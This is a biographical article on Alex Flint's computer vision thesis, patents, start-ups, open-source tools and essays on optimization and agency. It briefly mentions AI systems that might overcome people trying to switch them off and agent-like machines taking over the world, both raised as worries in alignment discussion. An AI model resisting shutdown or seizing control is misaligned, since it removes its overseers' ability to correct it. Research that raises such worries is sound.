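# Alex Flint: from computer vision research to writing on AI alignment

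## Doctoral research in computer vision at Oxford

Alex Flint is an engineer and writer on artificial intelligence who earned a doctorate in computer vision at the University of Oxford and co-founded the delivery-robot company Zippy.ai. Since about 2020, Flint has written under the name alexflint about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. These essays appear on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for more technical alignment work.

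Oxford awarded Flint a DPhil, its name for the PhD, in 2012 for the thesis *Geometric context from single and multiple views*. Flint wrote it in the Active Vision Lab, a research group in the Department of Engineering Science. The thesis is about how a computer might work out from pictures alone what kind of place it is in and where the floor, walls and ceiling are.

Flint published papers alongside the doctoral research. The CSAuthors database, on its page *Alex Flint*, lists one from 2007, papers at the main computer vision conferences in 2009, 2010 (two), 2011 and 2014, and one from 2012 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

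### Recognising places by texture

Some methods recognise a place by its landmarks, which are distinctive patches, such as the corner of a poster, that a program can find again in another picture. These methods have trouble with blank walls, which take up much of the footage when someone carries a camera through a building. Flint observed that frames from a moving camera often contain very few landmarks. The texture of the whole frame may still identify the place, because carpet, brick and rows of book spines look different even when no single patch stands out.

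The thesis takes its tools for this from texture recognition. A typical method runs a set of small filters over the image, each responding to edges or blobs of one size and direction. It sorts the responses into a fixed vocabulary of small patterns and counts how often each pattern occurs. A classifier trained on labelled pictures then compares the counts with those of known kitchens, corridors or offices.

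Flint tested the system against Gist, a well-known descriptor that also treats the picture as a whole. Gist averages filter responses over the cells of a coarse grid, so it roughly records what lies where in the frame. According to *Geometric context from single and multiple views*, the texture method did better than Gist on several classification tasks. But a robot can't work out where it can drive from a label such as "corridor", and most of the thesis is about geometry.

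### From scattered points to walls

By 2012 computers could already track a moving camera well, using two families of methods called structure-from-motion and SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Both follow small image patches from frame to frame and solve for the camera's path and the patches' positions in space together. The resulting map is a sparse cloud of points, with many around posters and door frames and almost none across a painted wall. These methods locate the camera accurately, but the map doesn't identify surfaces such as the floor.

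Flint's remedy was to make strong assumptions about the shape of buildings. In a "Manhattan world", every surface lines up with one of three perpendicular directions, like the city's blocks and towers. The indoor version allows only one flat floor, one flat ceiling parallel to it, and vertical walls between them. Lee, Hebert and Kanade proposed it in 2009 for reconstructing a room from a single photograph. Flint applied it to multiple views, and in his thesis he claims to give the first in-depth analysis of the model.

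The assumption simplifies the problem. When the camera is level, each column of pixels shows ceiling at the top, one wall in the middle and floor at the bottom, and the wall's two boundaries are related. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and 1 metre below the ceiling, with a focal length of 600 pixels, a wall 3 metres away meets the floor 600 × 1.5 / 3 = 300 pixels below the horizon and the ceiling 600 × 1 / 3 = 200 pixels above it. For a wall 6 metres away, the figures are 150 and 100. The ratio stays at three to two, so one boundary fixes the other, and either gives the distance to the wall. A whole room in three dimensions can therefore be described by a single line drawn across the picture from left to right, plus the direction each wall faces.

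Along each wall, the line must run straight towards one of two vanishing points (the places in the image where parallel horizontal edges appear to converge). It can change direction only at a corner or where one wall hides another.

The indoor Manhattan model assumes a moderate amount of structure compared with the alternatives. In their teaching survey *Room Layout*, Fidler and Urtasun (2015) order the options from labelling each pixel separately, which assumes no structure, to fitting one box to the entire room. Labelling pixels separately can produce a physically impossible room. A single box cannot describe an L-shaped corridor, but the indoor Manhattan model can.

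### Weighing the evidence

Flint wrote *Manhattan Scene Understanding Using Monocular, Stereo, and 3D Features* (2011) with David Murray and Ian Reid for the International Conference on Computer Vision. The paper treats finding the right line as a question of probability and draws on three kinds of evidence.

One source of evidence is the appearance of a single image. The system learns from labelled pictures which colours and textures tend to go with which surfaces. Another is a comparison between views. A proposed layout determines where a spot on the wall should appear in a second photograph, and if the layout is right, the two spots should match in colour. The last is the point cloud, whose measured points should lie on the proposed walls or in front of them, where the furniture is, and only rarely behind them.

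Bayes' rule combines these with a prior belief about what rooms are like:

P(layout | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | layout) × P(layout)

The layout that makes the right-hand side largest is the "maximum a posteriori", or MAP, layout. If the three kinds of evidence are independent once the layout is fixed, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each possible wall position in each column then has a score, and a layout's score is the sum over its columns, minus a penalty for each corner. The penalty expresses the prior that rooms with few corners are more common than rooms with many. Without it, the line would jump at smudges on the wallpaper.

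An image 640 columns wide with 200 possible boundary heights per column allows 200 to the power of 640 candidate lines before geometry rules any out, which is too many to search one by one. Dynamic programming, a standard technique for problems that break into a sequence of steps, avoids this search. Flint, Mei and colleagues had applied it to interiors the year before, in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Reconstructing Building Interiors* (2010).

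A toy example with an image four columns wide and two candidate walls, A and B, shows the mechanism. The top two rows of the table hold made-up scores for how well each wall fits the evidence in each column. Every switch from one wall to the other is a corner and subtracts 2 points from the total.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for wall A | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
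| Score for wall B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Best total ending on A | 6 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| Best total ending on B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The program fills in the lower two rows from left to right. A layout that ends on B in column 2 was either already on B, with a total of 1, or came from A, with a total of 6 − 2 = 4 after subtracting 2 for the corner. The second is better, so the entry is 4 + 4 = 8. The best layout that ends on A in column 2 stayed on A, which gives 6 + 3 = 9. The program fills in columns 3 and 4 by the same comparison. The highest final total is 18, on wall B, and tracing back the choices that led to it gives the layout A, A, A, B, with one corner between the third and fourth columns.

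Picking the better wall in each column separately would have given the layout A, B, A, B. Its raw scores add up to 21, but the penalties for its three corners reduce the total to 15. The dynamic program never scored that layout as a whole. It could discard the layout early because, for each wall in each column, only the best-scoring sequence of walls leading to it can be part of the best layout.

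Each entry in the toy example needs one comparison, between staying on the same wall and switching from the best alternative with a corner penalty, so doubling the number of columns doubles the work. The full model has many more wall positions and must also respect the vanishing-point rule. For this model, the thesis reports an algorithm that finds the exact MAP layout in time linear in the size of the image.

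The program is exact in that it finds the best layout the model allows, but in a room with a sloping ceiling that layout is still wrong. Exact search makes errors easier to diagnose because they must come from the model or the evidence. Faster approximate methods can miss a good layout that the model allows, which leaves it unclear whether the search or the model was at fault.

Flint, Murray and Reid report that inference took about 100 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, after less than a second spent computing image features. That is too slow to keep up with video, but fast enough to be of interest for a robot that moves at walking pace. They also report that the system picked out the main boundaries of indoor scenes while ignoring clutter and decorations, and that it outperformed the state of the art as of 2011 in their experiments. The paper's abstract gives no accuracy figures, so it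 can't be used to estimate how often the system got a room wrong.

Neural networks have since replaced these methods. Later systems used a network to choose the type of room from a short list and mark its corners directly in the image. Networks trained on very large collections of scenes can now estimate dense 3D shape straight from photographs, without a hand-written rule that walls must meet at right angles.

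### Learning from labelled rooms

The scores in the toy example were given. A working system has to compute them from image features, which requires deciding how much weight to give each feature. In the last part of the thesis, the computer learns these weights from rooms that people have labelled by hand.

The output is a complete room layout whose parts constrain each other, so ordinary classification is unsuitable. Researchers call this kind of problem structured prediction. Fidler and Urtasun list several methods for rooms, including structured support vector machines, which adjust the weights until the true layout scores higher than every false one by a margin.

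The toy example can also be trained. Suppose a person labels the scene A, A, B, B, with the corner in the middle. Under the scores in the table, that layout gets only 15, while the program's choice of A, A, A, B gets 18. The two layouts differ in column 3, so training raises the score for B there from 2 to 4 and lowers the score for A from 5 to 3. The true layout now gets 17, but A, B, B, B gets 18. A second correction raises the score for A in column 2 from 3 to 4 and lowers the score for B from 4 to 3. The true layout then scores highest, with 18 against 17 for the next-best layouts.

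So each correction can introduce a new mistake, and the learner has to search all the layouts again to find it. Training may repeat this search thousands of times, so a fast exact search is also useful here. In real training, the corrections change the weights on image features, which all scenes share, rather than the scores of one picture. What the system learns from one labelled room can therefore apply to a room it has never seen.

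Training also needs a loss function, which measures how bad a wrong answer is. Misplacing a wall by a few pixels should count as a smaller error than missing a corridor. The loss could be based on the number of pixels given the wrong surface label or on the error in depth. These measures can give different results, because a boundary far down a corridor that is off by a handful of pixels may put the end wall several metres out of place. Flint showed how to train the system for two realistic loss functions.

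The same learner handled single photographs and multiple views, with only the features changed. This is probably the neatest result in the thesis, because it means the geometry and the search did not depend on where the evidence came from. *Geometric context from single and multiple views* also describes the set of possible layouts as having some of the most complicated internal constraints that anyone had yet tackled with structured prediction. That is the candidate's own assessment, but the layouts are indeed constrained to one floor, one ceiling, walls in two directions, and corners only where a building could have them.

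### Whether the records describe one person

The thesis is by an "AJ Flint" in an engineering department. Flint's public profiles do not show whether that person also founded a robot company and writes about AI alignment. Flint's biography on the Alignment Forum reads only "Independent AI alignment researcher", and the alexflint profile on the Effective Altruism Forum has no biography.

A matching name is weak evidence by itself. For example, *Alex Flint* lists a 2023 paper on measuring how challenging people find video games among the Oxford engineer's publications. The paper has nothing in common with the titles that can be tied to Oxford and comes nine years after the previous paper listed. It quite possibly belongs to a different Alex Flint whom the database has filed under the same heading.

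The better evidence is circumstantial. In an appendix to the 2020 essay *Search versus design*, Flint records spending several hours writing a small tool in Go, a programming language, and mentions already knowing a library that reads command-line options from tagged data structures, as a working software engineer would. That description fits go-arg, a Go library published under the name alexflint, but it also fits other libraries. The essay discusses neural networks for image recognition at some length. In it, Flint also admires methods that find the true best model over those that settle for a nearby one. One might expect this preference from someone whose doctorate rested on exact search, but many others share it.

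Flint also mentions robots in his forum comments, collected in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*. He asks another user whether they have ever ridden in a robot car without a safety driver, and elsewhere complains of seeing "shockingly few robots" in cities and airports. The founder of a delivery-robot company might well say that, but so might many other people.

The identification is therefore likely but not documented. It rests on the name, the user name alexflint, and a sequence of interests (cameras, robots, software, then AI) that fits one career. None of these sources contradicts it, but Flint does not confirm it in any of them. The link between the Oxford thesis and the forum essays is the weakest because only the name and subject matter connect them directly.

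## Companies, patents and software

After Oxford, Flint next appears in the record at Flyby Media, a New York start-up that wrote computer vision software for phones. One of its products was a shopping app called Shimmer. Kolodziei, in *Apple Acquires FlyBy Media AR Tech & Team*, writes that shoppers pointed the phone's camera at a product to find out more about it. Apple bought the company in January 2016 without announcing it, but gave VentureBeat its usual statement on acquisitions. Fortune (2016) reported that Flyby had worked with Google on Project Tango, a smartphone technology.

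Flint is an inventor on four US patents, all held by Apple. They cover two inventions, with two patents each for "Visual-based inertial navigation" (2016 and 2018) and "Localized map generation" (2018 and 2021). The work almost certainly came from Flyby, although the patents' owner and dates could suggest that Flint worked at Apple until 2021.

The patent *Visual-Based Inertial Navigation* (Flint, Naroditsky and colleagues, 2015) lists Flyby Media and the University of Minnesota as the applicants and dates the first filing to August 2013. AppleInsider's *Apple patent details visual-based AR navigation, confirms Flyby Media acquisition* lists Flint as one of the former Flyby employees on the patent. It mentions only two of the inventors, Oleg Naroditsky and Andriy Grygorenko, as working at Apple by then.

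The mapping patents name only Apple as owner, but they probably came from work at Flyby. The first filing dates from May 2014, twenty months before Apple bought Flyby. All four inventors also appear on the Flyby application, which the patents cite for the details of the method. The application for the last patent was filed on 16 March 2018, when Flint was at another company, so grant dates are a poor guide to when Flint did the work.

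### Tracking a phone indoors

GPS often fails inside buildings. A phone can add up the readings of its motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved, but small errors accumulate. Camera images correct this drift by showing fixed objects, such as a poster on a wall, that the phone can measure its movement against. The amount of data makes this difficult. Every frame adds another phone position, and often new objects, to the unknowns that the phone has to solve for while its owner keeps walking.

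Flint and the other inventors handled this with a sliding window. The software solves only for the last few moments, then moves the window forward and carries over a summary of what it discards. The summary is an information matrix, a table of how firmly the measurements fix each unknown and how the unknowns depend on one another.

A made-up example with one phone and one poster shows how the summary works. Information here means one divided by the variance, so a larger number is better. Suppose earlier frames have fixed the poster's position with information 3, and the phone has measured its distance to the poster with information 6. The matrix is then:

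| | Phone | Poster |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 6 | −6 |
| Poster | −6 | 9 |

To discard the poster, the software subtracts the part of the phone's entry that depended on the poster, which leaves 6 − (−6 × −6) / 9 = 2. This is correct because the two variances, 1/3 and 1/6, add up to 1/2, and the inverse of 1/2 is 2. Deleting the poster's row and column instead would have left the entry at 6 and made the phone's position seem three times as certain as it was.

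This operation is called marginalization. The patent's claimed method applies it first to the objects, then to some of the phone's past positions, and then scales the result by a constant such as the size of the window. The scaling presumably corrects for measurements that would otherwise be counted several times because they fall into several overlapping windows.

The inventors stated that such systems were accurate to within centimetres, compared with several metres for commercial services at the time. Patent examiners do not test such figures. The six inventors included Stergios Roumeliotis, a Minnesota professor who had worked on this kind of filter for years, but a patent does not record who contributed which ideas. US law does not require joint inventors to contribute equally, so Flint being listed first does not show how much Flint contributed.

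### Mapping a shop on foot

Flint, Naroditsky and colleagues (2021), in *Localized map generation*, use this kind of navigation to draw floor plans. A retailer asks for a map of a store, and a server offers the job to registered phones, for instance those nearby. The first user to accept gets the job, and the server withdraws the offer from the others. The user then walks the aisles with the camera running, perhaps in return for a gift card. From there the method has five steps:

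1. The phone records images, acceleration and rotation, each with the time.
2. The software finds details that recur in several images, such as the corner of a sign.
3. It compares possible paths and gives each a cost. The cost rises the worse a path fits the images, the motion readings and the moments when the phone stood still. The cheapest path is the first estimate.
4. It looks for images that have a lot in common with earlier ones, which suggests that the user has returned to the same spot. This is a "loop closure".
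5. It compares paths again with the loop closures included in the cost, and builds the map on the winner.

The fourth step matters because the position estimate drifts. Suppose the user circles a block of shelves in 100 steps, and the first estimate ends 2 metres from where it began. If a loop closure shows that the user is back at the start, and every step is equally uncertain, the least-squares correction shifts each step by 2 centimetres.

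The path still contains no walls. To add one, the user holds the phone against the wall for about a second, and the software records an edge there. The user can also draw boundaries on the screen and label doors and cashiers. Marking walls by hand is a little surprising, because Flint's doctoral research was about finding them in pictures automatically. The indoor Manhattan model may have been a poor fit for a shop full of racks and displays.

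A customer's phone can later download the map and find its position on it without using the camera. The phone counts footsteps by sliding the accelerometer signal along a copy of itself until the two match. If the best match comes at a shift of half a second, the phone counts 20 steps in ten seconds of walking.

The software also keeps many guesses, called particles, about where the phone is. It moves each guess according to the latest motion readings and deletes any that have left the map. A guess gains weight if the Wi-Fi strength the phone measures agrees with the strength on the map at that point. Copies of the heavy guesses then replace the light ones, and the weighted average is the phone's estimated position. With guesses at 2, 4 and 10 metres along an aisle and weights of 6, 3 and 1, the average is 3.4 metres. Averaging can fail, for example when the guesses split evenly between two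 neighbouring aisles and the estimate falls on the shelf between them.

The commercial idea was to reach people while they are deciding what to buy. In one of the inventors' examples, a customer looking at televisions in a Best Buy store receives discounts on their phone, possibly from a competing online shop.

The claims of the 2021 patent, the numbered paragraphs that define what it covers, are about the two-stage path and the map, so it protects none of the features just described. The claims of its 2018 parent, printed in RPX's *Localized map generation*, cover the phone held still at a boundary and the server that withdraws its offers. Neither patent is evidence that any shop ever used the system.

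### Zippy.ai and the move to Cruise

In *Why Our People Matter Most*, Vogt (2018) wrote that Gabe Sibley, Alex Flint and Chris Broaddus had started Zippy.ai in 2017 to build robots that would carry groceries and packages over the last mile to the customer. Kyle Vogt was a co-founder of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit, and he announced on 11 April 2018 that the Zippy.ai team was joining it. A Christopher Broaddus is also one of the inventors on Flyby's navigation patents, so the Flint of the patents and the Flint of Zippy.ai are very likely the same person.

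News reports called the deal an acquisition, but according to Axios (2018), Cruise hired the seven-member team and bought no assets. Axios also reported that a spokesperson denied the company was moving into deliveries. In a post explaining why Cruise wanted engineers, Vogt argued that a handful of good ones could make a car drive a short route within about three months, but that a commercial product was perhaps 10,000 times harder to build than a prototype. Vogt, who was writing about new colleagues, rated the founders' knowledge of machine learning, computer vision and simulation among the best in the industry.

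Zippy.ai raised $3.6 million in 2017, according to a US securities filing that Axios found. Some of its funding came from Homebrew, a venture capital firm that was also an early investor in Cruise. Homebrew's *Big Fish, Little Fish* (2018) describes Zippy as previously unannounced, so most people probably first heard of it when its team left for Cruise.

Homebrew had long hoped to work with Sibley, and explained the deal only by remarking that some combinations make sense. The firm had invested in both companies, so it was not a neutral observer. The founders may have had trouble with the robots or with funding, or Cruise may have made a good offer, but none of the three accounts establishes the reason. The accounts also give no job title for Flint at Zippy.ai, and no source describes what Flint did at Cruise or when Flint left.

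### Open-source software

Flint's motives are easier to find in the open-source software, because programmers tend to explain why they wrote something. One example is go-arg, a Go library on the GitHub account alexflint that dates from November 2015. It had 2,140 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) by May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *go-arg*, and 1,664 packages import it, according to the package index pkg.go.dev's *go-arg* (2025). Among the works from this part of his career that have usage figures, it is the most widely used.

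The go-arg library reads command-line options, which users type after a program's name. The programmer lists the options as fields in a struct, Go's ordinary way of grouping named values, and the library fills in their values. For example, typing `--workers=6` sets a whole-number field called `Workers` to 6. If the user leaves the option out, go-arg can use an environment variable or, if there isn't one, a default value. Other libraries often have separate functions for declaring an option and getting its value. In the documentation on pkg.go.dev, Flint calls Go's standard library for handling options awkward and many of the alternatives overkill for a simple script.

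A newer tool, httptap, belongs to the GitHub account of the Monastic Academy, the Buddhist community in Vermont where Flint has worked. Its introductory text does not name Flint, but the writer invites readers to "support me personally" and links to the donation page of the account alexflint. Ecosyste.ms' *httptap* preserves this text and dates the repository to October 2024. The link identifies the writer as Flint, who is very probably also the program's main author. The text also says that members of the Academy develop software together, so others may have contributed.

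The tool httptap lists the web requests that a Linux program makes. The idea came from a problem with Oracle's cloud service, whose documentation was partly out of date. Oracle's own command-line program worked, so the obvious next step was to inspect its requests. Tools such as Wireshark capture network traffic but usually can't decrypt it. The proxy server mitmproxy can decrypt it, but the user typically has to configure each program to use the proxy. With httptap, the user only types `httptap --` before the usual command. In one example, the download program curl requests the Academy's home page, receives a redirect and stops. A short Python script makes the same request and follows the redirect to the page, and httptap lists both requests.

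httptap intercepts the traffic by starting the program in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process its own network connections and routing rules. This namespace has only two connections, one for traffic that stays inside it and one through a TUN device, a virtual network card that passes every packet to httptap instead of to hardware. The monitored program can reach the internet only through the TUN device, and the rest of the computer is unaffected.

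httptap receives the packets raw. Normally the operating system's kernel puts packets in order and confirms receipt, following the TCP/IP rules. Here httptap has to do this, using an implementation from gVisor, Google's open-source system for isolating programs. When the monitored program tries to connect to a website, httptap answers using the website's address. It then opens a second, ordinary connection to the real site and copies data between the two connections. Flint describes the TCP/IP part as by far the most difficult.

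This is enough to read unencrypted requests, but most sites use HTTPS. Before a program sends anything over HTTPS, it checks that an authority on its trusted list has signed the site's certificate. So httptap creates a new certificate authority every time it starts, and adds it to the list using a file and a few environment variables that only the monitored program can see. It can then issue a certificate for any site, decrypt the request, print it and send it on.

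The method fails with programs that ignore those variables. Some have a built-in list of authorities or accept only particular certificates (known as pinning), so they reject httptap's certificate and end the connection. In one of Flint's examples, kubectl, a program for managing clusters of servers, does not use the new authority, so the user has to turn off its certificate checks to watch its traffic. A program with pinned certificates may not have such a switch. Programs that protect their traffic this closely are often the ones users most want to inspect.

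httptap also has smaller limits. A monitored program cannot accept incoming connections, and every ping gets a reply, whether or not the other machine exists. Flint advertises that httptap runs without administrator rights. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, this is true only after users switch off two of the system's security restrictions, and the commands Linux Handbook gives for doing so need administrator rights.

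## Essays on optimization, agents and knowledge

Flint wrote most of the theoretical essays in 2020 and 2021 as an independent researcher with support from several sources. In the earliest posts, Flint credits OAK, a community in the Berkeley hills. By 2021 Flint was asking readers for donations to continue writing, and in a later post credits the Monastic Academy in Vermont. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, linked to one of the essays in its July 2021 recommendations, so it may also have funded some of the research.

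There is little evidence linking Flint to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at UC Berkeley. In *Our take on CHAI’s research agenda in under 1500 words*, from June 2020, Flint mentioned attending the centre's annual workshop the week before and coming away with a clearer picture of its research than ever, which sounds like a visitor's account. CHAI's *Our People* does not name Flint among the faculty, staff, researchers or research fellows. It lists only current members, so it can't rule out an earlier post, but there is no evidence that Flint ever had a formal role there.

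In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) proposes machines that aim to help people get what they prefer, start out uncertain what that is, and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. In the comments under the summary, Flint pointed out that this approach makes two uses of the agent model, which describes an intelligent system as a fixed algorithm that receives observations from its environment and sends back actions. Researchers use the model to think about the AI system, and the AI system then uses it to think about people. In much of his writing over the next year, Flint looked for ways to do without the agent model.

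### Optimization without an optimizer

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint asked what a program that minimises a function has in common with a crew that builds a house, since people use the word "optimize" for both. He starts by treating whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on as a single physical system. The program and its computer form one such system, and the builders, the bricks and the site form another.

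Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the target set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. A configuration is the complete physical arrangement of the system. For example, if someone removes a wall from a building site at night, the crew puts it back the next day, and the site still ends up with the house in the blueprint.

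Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping downhill. The function to minimise is (x² − 2)², and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). Flint's code takes very small steps, but with a step size of 0.05 a reader can follow it by hand:

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

From a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. From a first guess of 2, the slope is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Both runs then continue to 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If someone opens a debugger at that point and overwrites the estimate with 2, the program returns to 1.2 and approaches 1.414 again. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable like this while it was running.

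Flint allows any number as the first guess, but some fail. At 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate never moves. With the larger step, a guess of 3 jumps to −1.2 and settles on the negative root, while a guess of 4 jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and never returns. These failures don't undermine the definition, because Flint holds that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer finds its target. He describes an existential catastrophe in the same way, as life on Earth passing beyond the edge of its own basin.

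Three properties distinguish one optimizing system from another. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is changed. A robot and the vase it is moving divide cleanly, but a tree that grows back after being cut off at the base does not. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Rewriting a few memory cells will make the robot take its vase to another spot, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

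### What the definition excludes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had measured optimization by how unlikely the result would be if no mind had steered towards it. Flint looks at whether a system still heads for the same result after being pushed. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, and billiard balls that are moved come to rest somewhere else, so neither counts as an optimizing system under his definition.

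When a reader asked about a bomb, Flint answered that it does not qualify as an optimizing system, because rubble can take so many forms that the target set isn't small compared with the basin of attraction. An AI that systematically took things apart would qualify, if only because it would keep itself intact.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had supplied two harder cases. The first is a bottle cap, which counts as an optimizer under some definitions because it keeps water in a small region. Flint excludes it because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to get back in. The second is the liver. A person without one can't earn money, which raises the question of whether the liver optimizes that person's income. Flint thought this had no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that the liver doesn't optimize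 income but clearly does optimize other things, such as the stability of the body's chemistry. Filan seems right here, because refusing to look for an optimizer inside a system rules out some sensible answers along with the silly ones.

### Objections from readers

Several readers objected to the word "small" in Flint's definition. One pointed out that anybody can pad a system with dummy variables that the program resets to zero at every step. Ten extra on/off variables multiply the possible starting points by 1,024 and leave the number of targets unchanged, so the set of targets looks about a thousand times smaller by comparison, though the system does nothing new. The definition has no rule for choosing which variables count.

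An engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made a related complaint about the bottle. If the cap let molecules in but never out, all the water in the room would eventually end up in the bottle. That looks like optimization, but Flint had ruled the bottle out partly by defining the basin as the water already inside. The perturbation test distinguishes this cap from an ordinary one, since only the one-way cap brings a stray molecule back. The problem is that the analyst gets to choose the basin, when it should be the set of starting points that actually lead to the target.

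Another reader asked about someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Faster is always better for this person and no particular speed is the target, so a ranking of outcomes fits better than a target set. Flint first answered that allowing rankings would make the definition include every system, because one can invent a ranking that fits any behaviour. After more discussion, Flint came to think that a ranking might work, given some measure of how tightly it constrains the system.

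A program could also minimise (x² − 2)² by algebra, setting the slope to zero and solving for x in one step. It has no running estimate that someone could disturb, so it fails Flint's test even though it prints the same number as the program that passes. This is a problem if the definition is meant to cover everything people call optimization. It matters less if the definition is meant to pick out systems that are hard to interfere with, which are the ones that worry people about AI.

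In a long review posted with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer notes that mathematicians already call a target set of this kind an attractor, which Flint had acknowledged. The reviewer also notes that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system still in its basin will reach the target anyway. More seriously, the reviewer argues that the definition omits learning. An agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without learning in the definition, the reviewer argues, a list of optimization dangers has to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies than AI does.

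The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent. Flint had placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, but the example given for this middle category was a tree. The square-root program might qualify, though hardly anyone would call it AI. Flint conceded much of this when another reader brought up a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, agreeing that it counts as an optimizing system and that the definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency.

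### Uses of the definition

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, used Flint's definition of an optimizing system in the comments to restate the standard worries about AI. In Shah's version, a task is an environment plus a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it turns the environment into an optimizing system for that target. The more kinds of task an AI can solve, the more general it is. As systems become more robust, the disturbances they overcome may include people trying to switch them off.

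Flint also defined an aligned AI in the same terms. A person trying to get something done already forms an optimizing system with their surroundings. An aligned AI is one that changes how quickly or reliably that system reaches its target without changing the target. Both agreed that intentions are very hard to express this way, because the definition is based only on behaviour seen from outside.

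Forum writers still link to the essay as a reference, though a link does not necessarily mean they agree with it. Posts linking to it include *What Is The Alignment Problem?* and *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* in 2025, *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* in March 2026, and *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* in May 2026. One later writer on optimization credited Flint with the idea of building the subject on dynamical systems, but did not treat the framework as finished.

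The undated wiki page *Defining optimization* discusses the problem of the ball in the valley under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". It notes that most attempted definitions will count any system that starts in a basin of attraction as optimizing, although people generally care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

### The agent model as one lens

In *Beware over-use of the agent model* (2021), Flint turns to the agent model, which the optimization essay had tried to avoid. Some parts of the world have far more influence over the future than others. On Earth these are mainly the eight billion people, so watching them helps predict what will happen here. Flint compares this to a theorem in complex analysis. The integral of 1/z once around zero is 2πi whatever the shape of the loop, because only the singularity at zero matters. He stresses that the comparison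 is only an illustration and that people are not singularities in physics.

The agent model is one way of looking at these influential parts. It leaves out how the sensors and motors work and what hardware the algorithm runs on. Flint considers it a good abstraction for many purposes, including reinforcement learning. The danger is in having no other model, because someone with only one can't tell features of the world from artifacts of the model.

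In a later review of the post, Flint calls it "my central critique of contemporary artificial intelligence discourse" and states the argument more forcefully. Flint argues that people who believe they are agents deep down will assume that any other intelligent thing must be one too, and will build AI accordingly. The agent model, a rough description of humans, then becomes an exact description of machines, which may go on to take over the world. Flint compares the mistake to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that one forgets the two differ.

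This is plausible, but developers have another reason to build agents, which is that customers want work done. They might well build agents whatever they believed about the human mind. The essay also offers no second lens, and Flint asks readers to suggest one. One reader agreed with the argument but said they struggled to see what anyone should do about it.

### Control in the Game of Life

*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021) studies agents without assuming them, using a world whose simple rules don't mention agents. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and nothing in it is random after the start. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

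Flint asked whether someone could fill in one small region of a huge board so that, for almost any random contents elsewhere, the whole board would later show a chosen picture, such as a smiley face. He conjectured that a pattern that did this would have to perceive, think and act somewhat like an AI. If so, perception and action would be requirements of control rather than assumptions that people bring to the subject.

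The practical obstacle is that a random board soon settles into scattered debris, which Life enthusiasts call ash. A machine has to clear this ash before it can draw anything, even though a single stray collision can wreck it. In a later review of the post, Flint quoted Dave Greene, a Life enthusiast, who reported that the technology for clearing random ash was not entirely proven but looked a lot more likely than it had a year earlier. This is encouraging, although the machine would still have to do the drawing after clearing a space.

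A reader suggested starting from the smiley face and working backwards. Flint replied that the general problem is NP-hard, because each cell in the final picture constrains nine cells in the step before. This means that no known method solves every case quickly, though he added that many cases are easy in practice. Even if it succeeded, working backwards would give only a starting board for that one picture, with every cell fixed. Flint wanted a pattern that works in unfamiliar surroundings, which presumably requires it to detect what is around it.

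### Four failed definitions of knowledge

Flint looked for a physical test of whether a region of the world is gaining knowledge about the rest in the sequence *The accumulation of knowledge*, which is still featured on Flint's forum profile. The test was meant to work in the Game of Life as well as on Earth. Flint tried four versions of the idea that knowledge is a match between a map and a territory, and found a counterexample to each.

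| Knowledge accumulates when... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the map comes to resemble the territory | A map stored in a computer is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like the coast |
| the map gains mutual information with the territory | A rock in sunlight |
| the digital states of the map gain mutual information with the territory | A camera that records everything |
| behaviour becomes better fitted to the surroundings | A chart that nobody lives to use |

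Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a lamp is on exactly when a fair coin has landed heads, the lamp carries one bit of information about the coin. The measure doesn't depend on what the map looks like, so it works for the computer. But it also implies that a rock learns whenever light falls on it, because the light disturbs particles in the rock's surface, and in principle those particles then carry an enormous amount of information about the surroundings.

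The third definition excludes the rock by counting only digital states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, which follow predictable rules whatever the individual atoms are doing. A video camera has such states, so by this definition it would gain more knowledge of a room by filming it than a person would by studying it, although only the person could use what they learned.

Flint then tried to define knowledge by its use, but this seems to exclude knowledge that nobody gets to act on. If a crew charts an unknown coastline and their ship sinks on the way home, nobody ever uses the chart, yet the crew still seem to have been gaining knowledge as they drew it. The definition could instead count what would have helped if the ship had returned. But whether a chart helps depends on the goal, since one that helps a fisherman may be useless to a geologist, so someone has to specify whose goal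 counts.

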